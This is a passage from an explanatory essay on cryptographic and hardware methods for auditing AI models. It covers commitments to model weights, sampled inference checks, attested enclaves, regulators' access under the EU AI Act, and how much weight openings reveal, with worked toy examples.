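1. **Setup.** The verifier downloads the public weights, computes their Merkle root and prepares a secret key for checking the model's matrix multiplications.
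2. **Commit.** The provider runs the model normally on its graphics chips (GPUs) and keeps some of the intermediate results. With each answer it returns a short receipt that fixes the trace, the prompt, the settings and the random numbers used to choose words.
3. **Audit.** The verifier challenges some of the tokens, and the provider opens the corresponding parts of the trace. A routine audit samples 10 layers, while a deep one covers all of them.
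4. **Verify.** The verifier checks the opened values on an ordinary processor.

Matrix multiplications make up most of a language model's computation, and the verifier checks them with a shortcut named after Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix W with rows (3, 5) and (2, 0). For the input x = (1, 2), the correct output y is (13, 2). During setup, the verifier picks a secret random vector r, say (7, 4), and uses it to combine the rows of W into v = 7 × (3, 5) + 4 × (2, 0) = (29, 35). To check an output, the verifier compares r · y with v · x. Here both are 99. If the provider had claimed (14, 2), r · y would have been 106.

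For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of almost 17 million. The vector r has to stay secret, because a provider who knew it could find false outputs that pass, such as (17, −5) in the example, which also gives 99.

The shortcut works for exact arithmetic, but part of each *attention* layer, which combines information from different words, uses floating-point numbers. These can vary slightly with the hardware, so the verifier recalculates this part and accepts small differences. In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, more than 99.8% of the values were within one rounding step of the provider's, and the largest differences were eight and nine steps. A provider could try to hide a change within this tolerance.

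Recording the trace slows text generation by 12–14%. This excludes the time needed to build the commitments, which LambdaClass measures separately. The provider must also store the intermediate results for as long as a user may challenge the answer. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, checking takes about 1.3 milliseconds per challenged token in a routine audit and about 10 milliseconds for a full check of one token. At these speeds, a customer with a laptop could check a long answer in seconds.

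CommitLLM works only for models with open weights, because the verifier needs W to compute v. This rules out most leading American models.

### Sampling with secret weights

*IMMACULATE* (2026) extends random auditing to secret models. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to run. As it serves answers, it records the model's scores for the possible next tokens, which takes about a kilobyte per token. An auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer. After receiving the answers, it reveals its identity and demands a proof of how closely the recorded scores match those of the committed model. Because the provider proves only a small share of its answers, the system reduces throughput by less than 1%.

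All three systems already commit to the weights with a hash or a Merkle tree. A polynomial commitment could make it easier to keep the weights secret. In a version of CommitLLM for closed models, the provider would first fix the input x and output y, and the verifier would then reveal r. The provider would prove that r · (Wx) equals r · y for the committed W. Sumcheck can reduce this claim to an evaluation of the weight polynomial at a random point. The verifier would never need W, but the provider would also have to hide x and y, because enough such pairs would reveal W. Many zero-knowledge systems check matrix products in a similar way, so this version would bring back some of their computational overhead.

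But polynomial commitments need not be slow. *TensorCommitments* (2026) applies them to a model's activations and reports extra work equal to 0.97% of a normal run for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier. It limits this overhead by checking only selected layers.

A commitment also lets an auditor start with a check that takes little compute and ask for a stronger one if something looks wrong. *Seal, Then Sample* lets an auditor move from a few sampled layers to all of them using the same commitments. It does not claim that a proof covering only a few layers authenticates the whole answer. I think sampling works well for catching a provider that routinely cuts costs, but an auditor who worries about one dangerous answer in a million would need to check almost everything.

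### Attested hardware

Secure hardware could give assurance about every answer without a mathematical proof of any of them. A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and is designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside.

An outsider needs some way to know what is running in an enclave on somebody else's computer. *Remote attestation* provides this as follows.

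1. **Measure.** As the enclave starts, the secure hardware computes hashes of its firmware and the software it loads.
2. **Make a key.** The enclave generates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
3. **Sign.** The hardware signs a report containing the hashes and the enclave's public key. The signing key is built into the hardware, and nobody is supposed to be able to extract it.
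4. **Check.** The outsider verifies the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of software that they have reviewed.
5. **Send.** The outsider encrypts data with the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can read it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety tests inside a hardware enclave. The developer sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted test questions and code. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The two sides post this statement to a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

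An enclave protects both sides' secrets, whereas a zero-knowledge audit normally protects only the developer's. In a zero-knowledge audit, the developer has to run the auditor's test itself to make the proof, so it sees the questions and could train its next model on them. An enclave can run the test without showing the developer the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with its weights rounded to four bits. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, while the lack of a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves don't support, raised it about 22-fold. The team thought that using GPUs with built-in enclave features could reduce the cost to as little as five times that of ordinary use. Even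 without a GPU, the prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, while nanoGPT, a model about 30,000 times smaller, took 46 minutes per token in the zero-knowledge tests by South and colleagues.

Companies already offer enclaves to customers. Tinfoil (2026), which runs language models in them, notes that ordinary attestation covers only what the enclave contains when it starts. Model weights are so large that the server usually loads them from disk afterwards, so the signed report may not cover them.

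Tinfoil's solution is a weight commitment. Its Modelwrap software splits the model's files into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root goes into the enclave's startup settings, which the hardware measures and signs. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system hashes it, checks it against the root, and refuses to load it if it doesn't match. In Tinfoil's tests, which included a model as large as 554 gigabytes, this increased the initial loading time by about 80% but did not slow the model once it was in memory.

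Anyone can check a public model by recomputing the root and comparing. If the model is private, customers can still verify that its weights stay the same from one day to the next without learning what they are.

### Whom the hardware asks people to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in several other parties. The most important is the hardware manufacturer, because anyone with its signing keys could produce a valid report for an enclave that doesn't exist. In the Nitro prototype, Amazon both made the secure hardware and owned the computers. Customers must also trust whoever reviewed the attested software, since an accurate report is of little use if the software is flawed.

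They also have to trust that nobody has broken into the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known types of attack, including side channels, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the IT company noze, notes that according to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 chip's enclave features are not meant to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. This may be acceptable for a bank that rents a server from a cloud company, but it is more of a problem in an audit, because the party under suspicion may own the building where the chips are and have the time and money to tamper with them.

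One remedy is to run the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a cheat would have to break all of them to fake the result. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, this puts the weights in several kinds of enclave, and a thief would need to break only one.

A polynomial commitment could limit the damage from a broken chip. While the hardware is still trustworthy, an enclave could load the weights, compute a KZG commitment to them and sign the result. If researchers later found a flaw in the chip, reports made after the discovery would lose their value, but the commitment would still be binding. The developer could keep making zero-knowledge proofs about the same weights, which anyone could check without trusting the chip. The commitment would also identify the model in the same way in every manufacturer's reports.

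### Direct access

Proofs, samples and enclaves all rely on tests chosen in advance. Many auditors of AI models think this misses the hardest part of the job, which is working out what to look for.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With *black-box* access, auditors can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With *white-box* access, they can also see its weights and activations, compute gradients and train it further. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

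Black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because a model has far too many possible inputs to try. They are particularly bad at finding *backdoors*, harmful behaviours that appear only in response to a specific trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

White-box access gives auditors better tools for each of these problems. They can use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, including nonsense strings that no human tester would think to type. They can train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability the developer tried to remove returns. They can also study how the model represents information. For example, an auditor who worries that a model tailors its answers to please conservatives and liberals could get some evidence by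 testing a thousand conversations, but Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's activations reveal the user's politics. If they don't, the model is much less likely to tailor its answers to those politics.

Outside-the-box information, such as training data and internal documents, can reveal problems whose causes are hard to see in the weights. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful content and child sexual abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Internal documents can also show whether a developer knew about a risk and released the model anyway, which regulators often want to know.

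A zero-knowledge audit function could compute gradients or examine activations, so proofs aren't limited to black-box tests. But white-box auditing is exploratory, and one surprising result suggests the next experiment. An auditor might run hundreds of experiments in a week, and the developer would have to agree to each one and prove its result. I find this the most convincing objection to relying on proofs alone. Faster proofs would make each experiment quicker, but they wouldn't help auditors notice something strange in data they never see.

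*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) views black-box tests more favourably. It argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because the results describe how the actual system behaves, whatever its internal design. Black-box tests also carry fewer risks for the developer. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues more about how often deeper access is necessary than about what it can reveal.

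Developers' usual objection to white-box access is that their weights might leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work without taking a copy away:

- **Remote access.** Auditors send experiments to the developer's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. Auditors could first develop their experiments on a mock model to which they have full access.
- **Secure rooms.** Auditors work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in a similar way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
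- **Legal duties.** Contracts and professional rules bind auditors to secrecy, as they do in finance.

Someone with remote access may be able to reconstruct the weights from results that look harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for developers to challenge particular requests.

### What the European Union can demand

Casper and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it, as the European Union's AI Act now does. Under Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested from the provider is not enough to tell whether the provider is complying with the Act. It can also do so to investigate *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Act's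 scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

The article itself mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in which the European Commission sets out the details, goes much further. The access that the Commission requests may include:

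- the model's weights and source code
- internal access, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it.

The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder it. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This addresses the problem of developers learning the test questions, at least when the evaluators run the tests themselves. Outside experts must protect confidential information, and the Commission must consider any ties they have had to the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

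The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026, and the detailed regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Providers that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market.

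The Commission has few people to use these powers. In July, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The team could examine a few models closely, but it could not repeat a full white-box audit nearly as often as developers release new versions.

### What a commitment adds to an inspection

Even inspectors with full access to a set of weights may not know whether customers are using the same weights. If the developer has published a commitment, the inspectors can recompute it from their copy and any random numbers the developer added to hide the weights. A match shows that they inspected the model the developer committed to. A file hash would be enough for this step, but a polynomial commitment also lets the developer prove later, without another visit, that a given answer came from the inspected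 model.

Proofs could also make remote access more trustworthy. An auditor who develops an experiment on a mock model must trust the developer to run it on the real one and report the result honestly. For the few experiments that matter most, the auditor could ask for a proof that the developer ran the same code on the committed weights. People without the Commission's power to demand the weights could check that proof too.

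## What random checks of the polynomial show about the weights

An auditor can test a commitment by asking the developer to open it at random points. Each random evaluation combines all the weights and will almost certainly expose a change to one weight in a trillion. A weight opening, which shows only one weight, will almost certainly miss that change. The two are easy to confuse because with KZG the developer makes the same kind of proof for both.

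### Comparing two lists with one number

Suppose an auditor knows that the toy weights should be 3, 5 and 2, but the developer changed the 5 to a 6 before committing. The auditor's polynomial is 3 + 5X + 2X² and the developer's is 3 + 6X + 2X². At the point 4, the auditor expects 55, but the developer can only open the commitment to 59. The two polynomials differ by X, which is zero only at the point 0, so a random evaluation has a 1 in 97 chance of missing the change.

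The general rule is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. For polynomials in one variable, it says that two different lists of n weights give the same value at no more than n − 1 points. The proof is short:

1. Subtract one polynomial from the other. The difference d(X) is not zero everywhere, and its degree is at most n − 1.
2. If the two agree at a point a, then d(a) = 0, so X − a divides d(X) without remainder. Write d(X) = (X − a)q(X), where q has a degree one lower than d.
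3. If they also agree at another point b, then (b − a)q(b) = 0. In a finite field, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so q(b) = 0.
4. Repeat the argument with q. Each point of agreement lowers the degree by one, and a constant other than zero has no zeros, so there are at most n − 1 such points.

Two different polynomials, each with n weights as coefficients, agree at a random point in a field of p numbers with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For a trillion weights and a prime near 2²⁵⁵, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵, far smaller than the chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption key on the first try.

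The multilinear encoding has an even smaller bound. A trillion weights need 40 variables, and the chance that two different lists agree at a random point is at most 40/p, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁶. The difference between their polynomials has the form A + XB, where X is the last variable and A and B involve only the others. Once the other variables have random values, either B is zero, which is unlikely by the same argument with one variable fewer, or exactly one value of X makes the difference zero. Each variable therefore adds at most 1/p to the chance that the lists agree.

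These bounds hold however many weights the developer changed and however small the changes were, so a mismatch does not show how different two models are. Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount produces a mismatch, and so does replacing the whole model. Laying out the same weights in a different order also produces one, since the polynomials for 3, 5, 2 and 5, 3, 2 agree only at the point 1. The auditor therefore has to use the same layout, scaling factors and rounding as the developer.

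The developer also must not know the point before committing. If the auditor always used the point 4, a developer could commit to −1, 6, 2, which gives −1 + 24 + 32 = 55, the same value as the real weights. In a non-interactive proof, the developer can compute the point by hashing the commitment, so that changing the weights also changes the point. A dishonest developer could try many false lists, hoping for a point where one matches the real weights' value, but with a trillion weights, even 2⁸⁰ attempts would have only about a 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ chance of success.

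### Opening individual weights

In the toy example, an auditor who opens one of the three weights has a one in three chance of finding the altered one. Opening two raises the chance to two in three, and the auditor must open all three to be certain of finding it.

If the developer has altered a fraction f of a large model's weights, k random openings include at least one altered weight with probability about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. The probability is slightly higher if the auditor never opens the same weight twice. When f is 1%, 459 openings give a 99% chance of detection, because the probability that they all miss is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%.

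| Share of weights altered | Number altered in a model with 8 billion weights | Openings for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | about 4.6 million |
| A single weight | 1 | 7.92 billion |

The number of openings needed depends on the share of weights altered and hardly at all on the size of the model. To catch a 1% change with 99% confidence, an auditor needs 459 openings whether the model has a million weights or a trillion. But if only one weight is altered, the chance of detection equals the share of the model that the auditor opens, so 99% confidence requires opening 99% of the weights. One random evaluation of the same model's polynomial would miss the change with probability at most about 10⁻⁶⁷.

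With a KZG commitment, opening a single weight takes the developer nearly as much work as evaluating the polynomial at a random point, because both normally require computing a quotient that involves all the weights. Opening a single weight takes much less work with a Merkle tree.

Weight openings help measure how much two models differ, because they show which sampled weights changed and by how much. The sampling bound from ZkAudit's censorship audit applies here too, so 14,979 random comparisons estimate the share of changed weights to within one percentage point, with 90% confidence. If a developer says an update altered only 2% of the weights, an auditor could test that claim this way. A random evaluation would show only that the two versions are not identical, which the developer has already disclosed.

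### Why both checks need a reference copy

These probabilities hold only if the auditor knows the right answer. Binding guarantees only that an opening matches the commitment. A developer who committed to 3, 6, 2 can open the commitment to 59 at the point 4 with a valid proof, and an auditor who has only the commitment has no reason to expect 55.

Weight openings have the same problem. Training could have produced almost any value for a given weight, so nobody can tell by looking at a 6 that it should be a 5. An auditor could open every weight of a tampered model and find every proof valid.

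Without a reference, successful random evaluations still show that the developer knows a complete list of weights, by the extractor argument described earlier, but those weights could be random numbers. Lycklama and colleagues argue in *Artemis* that a proof about a hidden model is generally of little use unless the model has known properties, which someone can audit or endorse separately.

Several things can serve as the reference:

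- *An earlier version that passed an audit.* If the commitments to the old and new versions use the same public parameters and layout and no added randomness, the auditor can simply compare the two strings. If the developer has added randomness to hide the weights, it can instead open both commitments at the same random point, and the auditor checks that the values match. The auditor doesn't need a copy of either model.
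- *A public model.* The auditor downloads the weights, computes the polynomial's value at a random point and compares it with the developer's opening. This takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which is much less work than recomputing a KZG commitment on an elliptic curve. *TensorCommitments* also relies on a public reference, since its verifier receives a signed copy of the model.
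- *A copy inspected on site.* An inspector with temporary access to the weights could pick a secret random point, compute the value there and leave with just those two numbers, which take up 64 bytes. The inspector could later ask the developer to open a published commitment at that point. The point must stay secret until the developer has committed, so the inspector would have to do the calculation on a computer that the developer can't monitor.
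- *A stated rule.* A developer might declare that every weight is an integer from −128 to 127, or that an update left certain layers unchanged. An auditor can compare individual weights with the range without knowing what their exact values should be.

A random evaluation mixes all the weights together, so it does not directly test whether each weight is in an allowed range. But the developer can turn a rule about the allowed values into an equation between polynomials, which the auditor can test at a random point. Suppose the rule is that every toy weight must be 2, 3 or 5. In the value encoding, h(X) = 68 + 29X + 3X² equals the three weights at the points 1, 35 and 61. If the rule holds, then (h(X) − 2)(h(X) − 3)(h(X) − 5) is zero at all three points, so X³ − 1 divides it without remainder.

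The developer commits to the quotient, Q(X), and then opens both h and Q at a random point. At the point 4, h is 38, Q is 78 and X³ − 1 is 63. The auditor checks that 36 × 35 × 33 equals 78 × 63 modulo 97, and both are 64. If one weight broke the rule, no polynomial Q would make the equation true at every point. If the auditor limits Q to degree 3, both sides have degree at most 6, so a false claim would fail at 91 or more of the 97 points.

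Many zero-knowledge proofs also use random checks to test their constraints. The auditor then tests the weights against a rule instead of a reference copy, and learns only whether they satisfy that rule. For example, if the rule requires every weight to be between −128 and 127, a list of random numbers in that range would pass just as a trained model would.

### Sampling stored files

Customers of online storage companies have a similar problem. Someone who has uploaded a large archive and deleted the original wants to know that the company still has all of it, without downloading it again. In *provable data possession*, which Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, the customer checks a random sample:

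1. Before uploading the file, the customer divides it into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each one.
2. The customer uploads the blocks and tags and keeps only the keys.
3. Later, the customer asks about a random set of blocks.
4. The company combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof, which the customer checks with the keys.

The tags solve the reference problem. The customer made them from the original file, so the company can't produce a valid proof for a block it has altered. A longer paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a 10,000-block file in which the company has corrupted 1% of the blocks. Checking 460 random blocks detects this more than 99% of the time, in line with the 459 weight openings above. For a 64-megabyte file, sampling cut the time per check from 1.8 seconds to 0.4.

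Like sampling a model's answers, random checks work well against a company that cuts costs on a large scale, but badly against one hiding a small accident. The team notes that changing a single bit can destroy an encrypted file, and a random sample would almost never find that bit.

Juels and Kaliski (2007) addressed this weakness in *PORs* with *proofs of retrievability*. They first considered a scheme much like the inspector's secret points. The customer computes several hashes of the file, each with a different secret key, and later reveals one key at a time. This gives a strong guarantee, but the customer must store a value for every future check, and the company must read the whole file each time.

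In their main scheme, the customer first applies an *error-correcting code*, which adds redundant data so that anyone can rebuild the file after losing part of it. The customer then encrypts the result and inserts random check blocks, called *sentinels*, which the company can't tell apart from the other blocks. To run a check, the customer asks for the values at some of the sentinels' positions.

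In the paper's first example, the company corrupts three random bits. The customer probably won't notice, but the code can repair the file. In the second, the company corrupts 20% of the file, which is probably too much for the code to repair, but each sentinel has about a one-in-five chance of revealing the damage. With 100 sentinels, the company would escape detection about twice in ten billion attempts. The encoding makes the file roughly 15% larger.

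Ateniese and colleagues used the same approach in their longer paper. An attack succeeds only if the code can't repair the damage and the sample misses it. With reasonable settings, adding a code reduced the chance of a successful attack from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰. But the company must not know which blocks protect one another, or it could destroy only a few blocks from the same group. The customer therefore shuffles and encrypts at least the redundant blocks.

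A developer who encodes its own weights would know the layout, so shuffling would not help an auditor. Polynomials avoid this problem by treating the whole list of weights as a single group. The toy polynomial 3 + 5X + 2X² takes the values 10, 21, 36, 55, 78 and 8 at the points 1 to 6, modulo 97. Any three of these values are enough to recover the weights. If the developer changes the weight 5 to 6, all six values change, becoming 11, 23, 39, 59, 83 and 14. An auditor who knows the original values will therefore catch the change by checking any one of them.

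If two lists of n weights differ anywhere, their extended lists of 2n values differ in at least n + 1 places. Each random opening from the extended list has a better than even chance of exposing a change, and seven openings expose it more than 99% of the time. A random evaluation uses the polynomial's values at all p points as the extended list, so a single opening is enough. Nobody has to write out this enormous list, because the developer can calculate any entry when the auditor asks for it.

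### Ethereum's data availability sampling

Ethereum, a blockchain whose record thousands of computers maintain together, samples an extended list of this kind on a large scale. Other networks process transactions on Ethereum's behalf and publish their data there in batches called *blobs*. If someone published only a commitment and withheld the data, nobody else could reconstruct the transactions. Every computer could check for the data by downloading every blob, but this would limit how much data the network could handle.

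Since December 2025, Ethereum has used PeerDAS, which extends each blob to twice its length. PeerDAS then divides the extended blobs into cells, each with a KZG proof that it matches the blob's commitment, as specified in the proposal *EIP-7594* (Ryan, Feist and colleagues, 2024). The cells at the same position in every blob form a column, and a computer that has half of the columns can reconstruct all the data. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), there are 128 columns, so any 64 are enough.

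To make the data unrecoverable, someone has to withhold at least 65 columns. A computer that requests eight random columns would receive all eight only about once in 370 attempts. Many computers request different columns, so the chance that most of them receive every column they request is far smaller.

A planned later version extends the data down the columns as well as along the rows. To make this data unrecoverable, an attacker has to withhold more than half of the cells in more than half of the rows, which is over a quarter of the total. *PANDAS* (2025), a design for distributing the data in time, describes a version in which each computer samples 73 random cells, or 40 kilobytes out of 140 megabytes. If a quarter of the cells were missing, all 73 requests would succeed less than once in a billion attempts.

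*A Documentation of Ethereum's PeerDAS*, by Wagner and Zapico, describes two guarantees of this kind of sampling. *Soundness* means that if enough computers accept their samples, someone can reconstruct some data from them. *Consistency* means that everyone with the same commitment reconstructs the same data. Neither guarantee restricts what the data contains, so a blob of random numbers would pass.

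The storage proofs have the same limit. A proof of retrievability shows that a customer could recover a file, but it doesn't show whether the file is any good. Juels and Kaliski add that the company storing the file can pass the check and still refuse to hand it over.

These guarantees could still be useful in an audit. A regulator might require a developer to keep old models for several years in case an incident needs investigating. The regulator could periodically ask the developer to evaluate the committed polynomials at new random points. A developer that had deleted part of a model could not answer unless it could reconstruct the missing weights.

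Error correction doesn't protect a model in use, though. Missing a tiny change to a stored file is acceptable because a customer who retrieves the file can run the decoder and recover the original. A chip running a neural network multiplies by whatever weights are in its memory, without decoding them first, so whether missing a tiny change is acceptable depends on how much that change can affect the model.

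### How much a tiny change can do

Changing a single weight can wreck a language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about 6.7 billion weights. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. When they instead removed 7,000 other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

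The team calls these *super weights*. Most of the models it examined had no more than three, and none had more than six. In Llama-7B, the super weight is in an early layer, where it produces an exceptionally large activation that persists through the rest of the network. Removing the super weight makes the model strongly favour common words such as "the". Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. The altered model's top prediction was "the", at 9%.

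An auditor who opened 459 random weights of Llama-7B would have about a 1 in 15 million chance of including its super weight. A random evaluation of the polynomial would catch the change to that weight with near certainty, provided the auditor had the polynomial's original value at the same point to compare. This edit is an unlikely form of cheating, since users would soon notice the model producing gibberish. But the experiment shows that the share of weights altered can be a very poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. It doesn't show that someone could plant a subtle harmful behaviour by changing one weight.

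Later work confirms the effect but leaves unclear how widely it applies. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose greatly in all of them. In Mistral-7B, accuracy on school science questions fell from 80% to 26%, about the same as guessing. In OLMo-7B, accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73% to 61%, even though perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold.

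The team also tested five newer models with no published super weights. Removing the two largest weights they could find in the relevant layers made almost no difference, so the team concluded that super weights do not matter equally in all language models. But Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and had already reported that a super weight need not be the largest. The newer models may therefore have super weights that a search by size missed.

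In another of the 2026 experiments, the team trained weights instead of setting them to zero. They trained only the 100 largest of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights, and accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to 25%, which is again no better than guessing. An auditor who opened 459 random weights would have had about a 1 in 28,000 chance of finding any of the 100.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a common method that adjusts whole matrices at once. This changed the attention matrices, which contain about 21% of the model's weights, and raised accuracy to 67%. If the changes were large enough to survive rounding, about 20 random openings would detect this harmless update 99% of the time. Random openings would almost certainly have missed the update that ruined the model.

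An auditor with a reference copy could improve the odds by deliberately opening the weights that matter most. Yu and colleagues published the positions of the super weights in several public models and found that these stayed in place after fine-tuning for chat. In other models, the auditor would first have to find them. The importance of whole layers varies too. *TensorCommitments* reports that, when noise was added to one layer at a time, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was most sensitive in the second quarter of its layers and the 13-billion version in the first quarter.

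Some newer language models consist partly of many smaller networks, called *experts*, and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of these experts causes a large drop in quality, especially in mathematical reasoning. An expert typically contains millions of weights, so random openings are much more likely to detect the loss of an entire expert than a change to one super weight. To find a smaller change inside one of these critical experts, an auditor would need either a random evaluation or a good idea of where to look.

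## How much the checks reveal of the weights

FlashProve's proofs reveal nothing about the weights, according to the statement from Anthropic that Constantin reports. A plain KZG opening hides much less, because it includes a value of the polynomial, and that value depends on the weights.

Each weight opening reveals one weight. 459 openings will probably catch a change to 1% of the weights, and they reveal very little of a model with eight billion. But finding a single altered weight this way would require opening almost all of them. A random evaluation reveals only one number, but that number gives the auditor an equation that the weights must satisfy.

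Suppose the lender opens the toy polynomial at 1, 2 and 3, and the values are 10, 21 and 36. The auditor can write:

- w₀ + w₁ + w₂ = 10
- w₀ + 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 21
- w₀ + 3w₁ + 9w₂ = 36

Subtracting each equation from the next gives w₁ + 3w₂ = 11 and w₁ + 5w₂ = 15, so w₂ is 2, w₁ is 5 and w₀ is 3. In the same way, n openings at different points always recover n weights. This is called interpolation, and computers can do it quickly even for very long lists.

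### Why small weights are easier to recover

If each weight could be any number modulo 97, the first two equations would leave 97 possible lists. But quantised weights are small integers, and an auditor who knows that every weight is between 0 and 7 can rule out all but two lists, (3, 5, 2) and (5, 2, 3).

A single opening is sometimes enough to reveal all the weights. Suppose the weights are 3, 1, 2, each an integer from 0 to 3. At the point 4, the polynomial's value is 3 + 4 + 32 = 39, which is 213 in base 4, and those digits are the weights in reverse order. The point 4 is unusually convenient, but other points also reveal a lot. At 10, the value is 213, or 19 modulo 97, and only one other list of three weights in this range gives 19.

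Counting bits gives an estimate of how many openings would determine a real model's weights. A list of n four-bit weights contains at most 4n bits, and each opening reveals one value in a 255-bit field, which contains at most 255 bits, so about n/64 openings could be enough. For eight billion weights, that is about 125 million openings instead of eight billion. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a firmer figure of slightly more than 144 million openings at random points, after which it is very unlikely that any other list of four-bit weights would fit all the values.

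This doesn't give an attacker a practical way to find the weights. With 64 unknowns for every equation, ordinary algebra leaves an enormous number of solutions, and the attacker has to find the one whose entries are all small integers. This closely resembles the *short integer solution* problem, which cryptographers consider hard enough to base digital signatures on. The usual attack, *lattice reduction*, can recover a few dozen weights, but it is impractical for billions when the attacker has barely enough equations. Each further opening makes the problem easier, until n openings let the attacker recover the weights by interpolation.

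Developers who commit to each tensor separately should be careful with small ones, because a single random evaluation of a tensor with 60 four-bit weights could be enough to recover every weight.

An auditor who can choose the points also has a much easier task in recovering the weights. Adding f(4) and f(−4) cancels the odd powers of X, and subtracting them cancels the even powers, so these two openings split one long problem into two problems of half the length. A larger set of points chosen on the same principle splits the list of weights into pieces short enough for lattice reduction. An honest developer therefore needs unpredictable points to protect its weights, just as auditors need them to catch a dishonest developer. Both sides could take the points from a public source of randomness.

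### Testing guesses against the commitment

A basic KZG commitment reveals information about the weights even before the developer opens it, because it uses no randomness. Anyone with a copy of the weights can check whether it matches the commitment. This helps an auditor with a reference copy, but it would also help someone who is offered stolen weights and wants to know whether they are genuine.

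Small updates are especially easy to recover. When the toy weights changed from 3, 5, 2 to 3, 5, 4, subtracting the old commitment from the new one gave [2τ²]. An outsider who suspects the developer changed just one weight can divide this difference by each possible size of change. Dividing by 2 gives [τ²], which is in the public parameters, so the outsider learns that the third weight rose by 2. Four-bit weights can change by only 30 different amounts, so the search takes 30 divisions however large the model is.

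Adding randomness, or *blinding*, prevents both attacks. With the random polynomial r from Kate and colleagues' second remedy, the commitment becomes

C = [f(τ)] + [r(τ)]′,

where [x]′ is x times a second starting point on the curve. Nobody may know how the second starting point relates to the first.

For the toy weights and τ = 10, f(τ) is 59 modulo 97. Suppose the second starting point is 7 times the first and r(τ) is 20. The commitment then contains 59 + 7 × 20 = 199, or 5 modulo 97. The weights 3, 6, 2 would give the same commitment if r(τ) were 74, because 69 + 7 × 74 is also 5 modulo 97. Every other list of weights also has a value of r(τ) that gives this commitment, so the commitment alone is no evidence of which list was used. The developer can't use this to switch models, because finding the 74 requires knowing the 7.

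### Proving a relation without showing the value

An ordinary opening of a blinded commitment still reveals f(z), but an auditor often doesn't need to know it. Suppose a developer has published two blinded commitments and says that both contain the same weights. The auditor can subtract one commitment from the other and ask the developer to open the difference at a random point. If the weights are the same, the difference is zero at every point, so the auditor learns nothing else about them. The developer could also open both commitments at that point and let the auditor compare the values, but this would reveal an equation about the weights.

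A *zero-knowledge opening* extends this idea to other relations. The developer proves that the hidden value satisfies some equation without sending the value, for example by covering it with a random mask. Suppose the lender wants to show that the weights f in its published commitment are the same as the weights g it used in a proof.

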